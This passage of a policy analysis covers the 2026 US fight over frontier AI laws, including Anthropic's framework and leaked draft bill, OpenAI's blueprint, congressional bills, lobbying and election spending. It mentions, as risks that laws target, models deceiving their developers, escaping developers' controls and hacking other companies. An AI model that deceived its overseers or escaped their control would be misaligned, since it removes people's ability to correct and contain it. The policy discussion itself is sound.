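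Each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the company's most capable models and publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company's conclusions. These reviews would go well beyond the Illinois audits, which only check whether a company follows its own plan. Anthropic also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggested the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random.

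Anthropic had changed its mind about some details since 2024. In its letter on SB 1047, it asked California to remove contractors from the whistleblower rules, but the framework protects them. The framework's definition of a reportable incident is close to the one in SB 53. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that hacked another company without doing either might go unreported.

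Amodei wrote in his essay that the government should have the release of unsafe models "blocked or reversed". The framework instead offers lawmakers several options. An agency could act if a company skipped the required reports or evaluation, chose an unqualified or biased evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the company's safeguards. The agency could then fine the company, forbid further releases until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

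The framework also includes options for restraining the agency. Congress could make it sue instead of issuing orders itself, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. For imminent catastrophes, Congress could let the agency issue an immediate order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic endorsed blocking power without saying how strong it should be, so two laws could both follow the framework even if one let the regulator stop a release the same day and the other required it to win a lawsuit first.

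### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI had published its own federal proposal eight days earlier. The blueprint was a large step towards regulation for a company that had wanted only a voluntary partnership in 2025. Khan (2026) analysed its provisions in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate the most capable ones before release. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year, and complying with the rules would not give them blanket protection from liability for severe harms.

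But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. For example, if the deadline were 30 days and the evaluation took 45, the public could get the model 15 days before the government knew how dangerous it was. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

OpenAI also proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override the states. Khan worries most that Congress could cancel the state laws before a federal system works, leaving the country with neither for years. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but there is still no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI has come in automating its own development.

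OpenAI's proposal was stronger on testing, and Anthropic's was stronger on enforcement. OpenAI wanted a government body to test models before release, while Anthropic would at first rely on private evaluators. Khan points out that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Anthropic wanted a bad test result to have legal consequences before anyone got hurt, while under OpenAI's blueprint the consequences would come mostly from lawsuits after harm had occurred.

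### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Congress already had its own proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had released in early June as a discussion draft for comment. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

The June draft had 45 sections, on subjects including schools and research computing. It would have required frontier developers to make disclosures like those in SB 53 and undergo regular audits by licensed outside organisations. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, mainly because federal officials could write detailed rules for the disclosures and audits. He noted that xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a bare, general framework, and that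 California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for such frameworks.

The draft was weaker on what happened after a bad audit, because a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might have been free to ignore the auditor's advice. The draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. No earlier preemption law contains that phrase, so its reach was uncertain. Bullock thought Congress should not pass the draft as it stood, but he would have accepted replacing state laws on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones.

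The June draft came out six days before Anthropic's framework, so the draft's audit provisions cannot have come from the framework. Anthropic's influence was more indirect. Bullock found that some of the draft's disclosure rules came almost word for word from SB 53, which Anthropic had publicly supported.

### What Politico published

Anthropic's draft, like its framework, would require independent evaluators to examine developers and their models periodically. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Hashim noted that evaluators could certify themselves and would have no standards to meet.

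An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's controls.

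The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft would also override the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws, but not state laws on matters such as child safety. State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

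| | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's leaked draft, October | Great American AI Act and FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Independent; the government might license, rate or assign them | Register and certify themselves; companies may pay them | Licensed |
| Power to write further rules | Yes, with limits on the agency's discretion | None on evaluators' standards or on what makes a model safe | Broad in the June draft |
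| Who can block a model | An agency, directly or through a court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Unclear in the June draft; the government, in the version of December |
| Grounds for blocking | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or one that finds a significant risk | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | None clearly stated in the June draft |
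| Security and automated AI research | Covers both | Covers both, better than FRONTIER according to Hashim | Covers them less well, according to Hashim |
| State laws | Overrides them only where a strong federal law covers the same function | Overrides state laws on frontier AI and bars states from suspending models | Overrode state laws at first; by December, spared stronger ones |

### Who could stop a release?

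Suppose a company plans to release a model in ten days. Its evaluator finds that the model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and that users can easily get around the safeguards. The company disagrees and intends to release the model anyway.

Under Anthropic's framework, the agency can act once the evaluator finds a significant risk, without having to prove that anybody is planning an attack. Congress's choice of options would determine whether the agency can stop the release itself or has to sue. The wording leaves a gap, because this ground for action covers a company's models "as deployed", which fits a model already in use better than one awaiting release.

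Under the leaked draft, the evaluator must first decide whether the risk is imminent. If the evaluator takes the full 72 hours to report, the Commerce Department has a week left to prepare its own case and get a ruling. The evaluator's opinion carries no special weight, so the department has to convince the judge from scratch.

The word "imminent" would probably be the hardest part. A terrorist might need months to use the model, and nobody can say who the terrorist is. Suppose the model creates a 10 per cent chance that somebody kills 2,000 people within two years. The expected toll is 200 deaths, four times the draft's threshold, but a judge could reasonably find that no attack was imminent, in which case the release would go ahead.

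OpenAI's blueprint would let a company release a model regardless of what CAISI found. Under the Great American AI Act, an auditor could call a company's safeguards inadequate, but it is unclear whether anyone could make the company improve them.

Without any of these laws, the Commerce Department could try to use export controls again, as it did on 12 June 2026, when it forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented. It was the fastest of all these routes but offered the weakest guarantee that officials had good reasons for acting.

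### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that the judge had to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. This slightly overstates the problem, because the department must prove an imminent catastrophe to win, so the judge would hear a good deal about the danger. But once the department has proved that, it is hard to see why the company's lost business should still count against an order.

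Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it even harder for a court to restrict frontier models. He has a good case about the states, because the draft would take away powers that their courts and legislatures have now. However, it would add a narrow power at the federal level.

Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This is the most damaging criticism because Anthropic had already warned of the problem. In June it described evaluator shopping and suggested licences, ratings, pooled funding and random assignment as remedies, but it then circulated a draft that let evaluators certify themselves.

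Hashim added that the draft was too rigid. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and with the state laws gone, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Laws rarely change quickly, and he pointed out that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027.

But he thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. These are serious risks, and the summer's accidents had made the first two look urgent. However, the provisions do little to make up for the draft's weak blocking power, because a government that learns of an escape still needs a way to respond.

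Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. He said Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its framework as a bill, and that the text did not contain everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length.

He conceded most on preemption, saying Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He said the draft included preemption because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation somewhere. That is a fair description of the politics, but it is a reason to offer preemption in exchange for a strong law, and critics complained that this one was weak.

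Cimino wanted courts to act quickly on blocking models in emergencies, as they can for urgent workplace dangers. He thought judges should apply a "meaningful standard" to prevent abuse, but not one so high that the government could never use the power. Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He noted that even in workplace cases, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

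Cimino's best defence was that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law. The framework had also recommended a definition in line with SB 53. But in SB 53 the thresholds determine which risks a company has to write about, while in the draft they determine when anybody can stop the company. Even if they are reasonable for paperwork, they may be much too high for an emergency. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

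Hashim and Mowshowitz both suspected that Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from the government. The company had reason to worry after losing two models to an export-control order in June, but the draft would have given it little protection from another one. Cimino said the draft did not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, so officials could have issued the same order again without asking a judge.

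### The November essay

On 30 November Amodei asked for considerably more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that federal legislation contain at least five measures:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test and audit the models.
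- Evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- A developer waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
- The government can block the training, internal use or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

The waiting period is a limit on recursive self-improvement. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and delayed a training run by at least six weeks. Using a forecasting model, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if maintained throughout, would postpone it by about two weeks. Delaying the training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two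 or three days. These are uncertain medians from a single model, but they suggest that the proposed law would delay full automation several times as long as Anthropic's voluntary waiting period.

The essay differs from the October draft on nearly every point the critics had attacked. Under its proposal, evaluators would need a licence or work for the government, and the government could block a model for posing an "unacceptable risk" without having to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei also wrote that a federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This position protects state laws even more than the June framework, which would have let a rigorous federal law replace them on the functions it covered.

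The critics can claim some of the credit. Within days of the leak, Cimino promised to revise the preemption clause, and no other event explains that promise nearly as well. The critics have a weaker claim to the waiting period and the embedded evaluators, because Amodei had already committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called for slower development in September. Cimino said in October that the company was still working out how to turn those ideas into policy.

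Amodei wanted decisions on blocking to follow a "well-defined administrative process" that would prevent arbitrary and secret judgements. Lifland supports the power to block but doubts that any procedure can remove contested judgements, because nobody can yet measure these risks well.

### Amodei's account of the draft

In his post of 7 December, as translated by 凤凰网, Amodei said the draft came about because some congressional offices had asked Anthropic to put its framework into legal language. He told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show that the company was serious and not just posturing in public. He also thought for the first time that federal AI legislation might do some good, after a year of attempts to override state laws without replacing them.

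He admitted and took responsibility for two mistakes: the team had packaged the text in a way that made it look like a complete bill, and the text overrode state law too broadly. He wrote that he had not read the text. If Anthropic had meant it as a real attempt to pass a law, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it in Washington, as he had done for SB 1047. He described it as less than a first draft, and as one part of something many legislators would put together.

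This is hard to reconcile with what the company said when the draft leaked. A spokesperson told Politico that "this bill represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". The spokesperson also called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Nobody at Anthropic seems to have called the draft a rough fragment that week, though Cimino said it was incomplete. A congressional office that received the text in September would have had no reason to think the company wanted something much stronger.

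Amodei had not read the draft, so he is less likely to have deceived anyone deliberately. This does not help Anthropic's reputation for careful advocacy, because legislators cannot tell which of the company's texts its chief executive has read. Staff who write the only available legal language may also influence a law more than the essays do.

Amodei's broader defence is that Anthropic asks for the same things everywhere, in its published proposals and in its lobbying. The comparison supports him on some points, since the framework included SB 53's thresholds and the option of going through a court. But the framework required a "significant" risk, and mentioned imminent risk only as a reason to act faster. It treated an evaluator's finding as grounds for action, while under the draft, the judge was to give that finding no deference. The framework also accepted preemption only in return for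 a law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft was a translation in that most of its parts came from the framework, but where the framework left a choice, the team tended to pick the version that was easier on developers.

Carelessness could explain this as well as self-interest could, though the result for Congress would have been the same. A team that wants a bill to look passable will choose the milder option each time, and each choice weakens the bill further.

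Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support moving beyond transparency to testing and audits that could block a release. That is true of the 2025 and 2026 debate, but Altman had asked for licences and compulsory tests in 2023, when OpenAI was already the industry's best-known company.

### Are agencies stricter when they answer to a court?

Amodei's argument for courts is a prediction about how officials behave: having to answer to a judge should make them stricter.

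The Trump administration offers a test, because it has had nearly arbitrary power over releases. By Bullock's account, it spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and then abruptly forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. By October it was running, under unpublished rules, what *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described as a licensing system in all but name. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group Protect Democracy is suing for information about those rules. Nobody outside the government can therefore tell whether officials now approve too many models or too few. The public record looks more erratic than lenient, which is a good reason to want a fixed procedure but is little evidence of whether one would make officials stricter.

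Another argument for courts, based on civil liberties, does not depend on strictness. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers free expression. A government that can switch off a model could threaten to do so because it dislikes the model's answers or the company's politics.

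The record of aviation regulation partly supports Amodei's view. The Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to certify an aircraft, but it let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Amodei had chosen the agency as his model for a regulator in June, but its wide powers had not made it strict.

The history of chemical regulation, which Cimino mentioned as a precedent alongside workplace safety, shows how a demanding court can make an agency stop trying to use a power. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not justified it well enough. The agency did not use the same provision to ban another chemical already on the market until after Congress had rewritten the law in 2016. That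 dispute was about a general rule, not an emergency order.

The larger weakness in Amodei's argument is that, under the leaked draft, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge before blocking a model but could have approved one without justifying the decision to anyone. An official who wanted to avoid work and the risk of losing in court would approve it. Judicial review would counter that incentive if the agency also had to publish its reasons for approving a model and outsiders could challenge them. Amodei's post leaves room for these requirements, but the draft did not.

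Anthropic's framework already contained a better compromise. In the virus example, an agency with provisional powers could stop the release on the day it got the evaluator's report, and a judge could then have, say, 30 days to uphold or cancel the order. The company would lose a month of sales if the agency was wrong, but if it was right, nobody would have used the model to make the virus during the court case. The government would act first, as Mowshowitz wants, and the agency would still have to defend its decision in court, as Amodei wants.

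### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

By 4 December Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier developers, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They are therefore closer to Amodei's November essay than to the draft Anthropic had circulated in the autumn.

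Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the mildest in that respect. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That is close to the licence Altman requested in 2023 and to the prior approval he called "disastrous" in 2025. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

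It is unclear how much Anthropic contributed to the changes to FRONTIER. Amodei asked for two of them, blocking power and respect for stronger state laws, in November, but Bullock, Calvin and other advocates had been pressing for much the same. In July, three months before the leak, Bullock also reported that Trahan's office had signalled that it might strengthen the enforcement of audits. Anthropic's public position may have made the changes easier to defend, although its private draft, if it had any effect, would have worked against them.

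Company support for the three bills is less clear. Amodei named none of them in his December post. According to Mowshowitz, the bills Amodei asked for in his November essay were three others, aimed at restraining China's AI development. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to his proposals for embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development, but its liability clause may be an obstacle because he wants a company to pay only when it has failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI would have to change its position more than Anthropic to support any of the first three bills. All three let the government stop a release and leave stronger state laws in place, whereas OpenAI's June blueprint withheld that power and would have overridden those laws.

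Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its two-year term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it passed. Even if the new Congress passed it in its first week, they would not apply until the middle of 2028, after the date by which Clark thinks AI might be improving itself without human help.

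## Lobbying budgets and election spending

AI executives and investors spent heavily to shape the Congress that will take up these bills in January. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. People connected with OpenAI supplied much of the money for the camp that wanted to override state AI laws, while the camp that wanted stricter rules got part of its money from people connected with Anthropic.

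### Federal lobbying

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies have to disclose their spending every quarter. In 2024 the newer companies still spent small sums. OpenAI spent $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, according to PowerMap (2026), which fits the quarterly figures Axios (2024) reported that October. The chipmaker Nvidia spent about $700,000, a seventh of what it spent in 2025.

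| Millions of dollars | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 6.0 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 13.1 | 3.6 or 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | 2.7 or 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | about 3 | 1.2 |

The 2025 totals for the four largest spenders come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg, and Anthropic's comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI spent a combined $2.4 million in three of the four quarters, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), so its total for the year was probably about $3 million. The higher figures for Google and Microsoft in spring 2026 come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

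Meta again spent the most on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* gives a combined total of about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, but 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) gives almost $6 million. POGO may have counted some money twice, because a company's own total includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same payments. Even the lower figure is about a third more than the three companies spent in the spring.

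These totals do not show how much each company spent lobbying on AI. Meta's lobbyists also worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy in the spring of 2026, so Meta may not have been the biggest spender on AI rules. The filings also list the subjects of lobbying but not the positions taken, so they don't show whether a company spent money demanding audits or opposing them.

Anthropic's lobbying budget is a poor measure of its safety advocacy because the budget also covers other issues. The company spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, when its topics included military procurement and its dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models. In the next quarter it lobbied on export controls, which had just forced it to withdraw two models. Some of the increase therefore went to defending its own business. But its spending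 had already passed $1 million a quarter in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), before either dispute peaked.

Companies also lobby through trade associations, which file their own reports. TechNet spent $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026, when it objected to the Illinois audits that OpenAI and Anthropic supported. Many other organisations also lobby on AI. Bloomberg Government estimated that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That is more than twice the combined total of the six companies in the table, even though their totals include lobbying on other subjects.

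The largest gap in these totals is state lobbying, which federal filings do not cover. Every binding American safety law for frontier developers so far is a state law, so the totals leave out what companies spent in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield on the bills that passed.

Industry figures can also gain influence without spending on lobbying. According to Issue One, the White House gave Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen seats on its AI advisory council.

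### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors.

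*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the network follows the model used in 2024 by Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Under this model, a committee raises a very large fund, attacks candidates who support regulation it dislikes, and pays for campaigns supporting allies in both parties. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) likewise lists punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules among the network's aims.

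Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. But filings released in July showed that it had collected only $75 million and had $31 million left, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action in November 2025 to oppose it. The non-profit can campaign on policy and, unlike a super PAC, does not have to publish its donors. It is tied to three PACs, one for each party and one for both. By the end of June 2026 it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

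Anthropic gave about a quarter of that, $20 million, on 12 February. Anthropic (2026) listed the priorities it shared with the group: transparency rules for the most powerful models, no preemption of state laws unless Congress passes stronger ones, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company gave another $20 million on 21 July. Together, the two gifts are more than ten times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

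Anthropic said in July that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence an election. In February, Anthropic had described the money as support for public education, without mentioning this condition. The condition restricts the gifts themselves, but they could still free other money for elections. Suppose a group wants to spend $20 million on policy advertising and $20 million on elections, and has $20 million in unrestricted money. A $20 million gift for policy advertising alone lets it spend all of the unrestricted money on elections. Anthropic's gifts would have had this effect only if Public First Action would otherwise have spent its other money on the policy work.

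Other money from people at Anthropic had no such limit. Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, and five other employees together gave more than $2 million. In April the company had set up AnthroPAC, a conventional PAC that gives directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily with up to $5,000 each a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

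Meta has its own super PACs, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project. Issue One reported that by the autumn of 2025 the company had promised them "tens of millions of dollars". The $79 million total covers only House and Senate races, so it excludes whatever these committees spent on state elections.

By October, Public First Action had raised more than $100 million, including Anthropic's second gift, though it could not spend all of that on elections. Leading the Future had reported $75 million by the end of June. It was therefore no longer true that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", as Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO in October.

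### The contest over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its main target. By 19 February its Democratic arm, Think Big, had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages against him, and Public First's Democratic arm, the Jobs and Democracy PAC, had responded by spending $450,000 to support him (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)).

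The advertisements against Bores attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration agency ICE, which was a sensible subject for a Democratic primary. The campaign could defeat Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, even if voters did not dislike the act, and other legislators would still know why its funders had spent the money.

By the end of the primary, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge put the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was 42 per cent of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, the party establishment's candidate.

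Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, although the other side spent nearly twice as much. The winner, Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores did not lose to an opponent of regulation. It is unclear whether the attacks on Bores caused his defeat, because Lasher had strong backing of his own and Public First's money may have offset the damage.

The race could discourage other legislators from sponsoring AI safety bills, since doing so can bring $8 million of attacks, or encourage them, since it can also bring $15 million of support. Carson promised a week later that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Public First could not keep that promise to every state legislator who sponsors a bill, though Leading the Future could not attack them all.

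### The primaries and the November results

Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics, combines AI and cryptocurrency committees in most of her totals. Her tracker (White, in *Election results*) covers the primaries for 88 of the seats where these committees later spent money in the general election. They got the result they wanted in 80 seats, did not get it in four and had mixed results in four. They succeeded in 91 per cent of the seats, but only 72 per cent of the money went to the winning side, so they did better where they spent less.

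After New York, the AI networks avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists the competitive races decided by the next morning. These are the ones in which AI groups had spent money:

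| Race | Who spent what | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: over $4 million for Darline Graham | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, in the primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, in the primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
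| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, in the primary | Won both |
| Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: about $2 million for four candidates | Lost all four in November |

In November, Leading the Future lost both of its races on this list, while Public First won two of three. The Alliance for a Better Future, a separate conservative group, ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against Buckhout.

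The results are weak evidence of what Public First called "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", because Democrats won control of Congress and every candidate in the table whom an AI group supported was a Republican. Most Republicans whom either camp supported in the closest races lost, including Public First's candidate in Alabama. Public First's best result was in Colorado, where it campaigned against a Republican.

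On the same day, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping the Democrats. In South Carolina the winner, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". These votes do not show whether people who object to a data centre near their homes also want outside evaluators for frontier models.

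### What a win rate leaves out

A committee that supports 50 candidates who each already have a 95 per cent chance of winning can expect 47 or 48 wins without changing any result. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, split the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half its money went to losing candidates.

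Spending on a safe candidate can gain the committee access or goodwill, because the candidate will be in Congress next year and may remember who helped. A count of wins does not include these benefits.

A committee's election losses can also understate its influence. A legislator who fears an $8 million campaign may decide not to sponsor a bill, and the committee gets what it wants without spending anything. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency committees' power in Congress depends on this fear, and that their losses in November have reduced it. The same probably applies to Leading the Future, which had a shorter record with which to deter legislators.

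There is little public evidence that either camp's money changed a legislator's position. Kathy Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act four months after Leading the Future launched, but technology companies were also lobbying her directly, and she had California's law as a model. Lasher campaigned on AI safety while Leading the Future was spending millions against a rival known for the same issue, so the threat of similar spending evidently did not deter him. The Illinois House passed its audit law unanimously in the same year, but OpenAI supported that bill, so legislators may have thought an attack from a network funded by its president was unlikely. A month after the midterms, California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills.

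Carson claims that the political risk now lies in ignoring the public's demand for safeguards. Polls give legislators some reason to believe this. In its February announcement, Anthropic cited a poll in which 69 per cent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. But if the public already wanted regulation, legislators had a reason to support it without Public First's money.

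The clearest change was that the committees moved from a very public fight in New York to safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough to pay for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

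## Whether the rules AI companies ask for protect those companies

Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026 to promote AI safeguards. Anthropic may have wanted safer AI, rules that hold back its competitors, or both. Its critics were already accusing it of wanting to hold back competitors long before the gifts.

### The accusation and the replies

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was answering an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes Clark describing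 AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download, had made the accusation earlier. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as quoted by Futurism. He repeated the accusation after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that, it said, AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. According to The Decoder, LeCun thought companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to win rules that would shut out open-source competitors.

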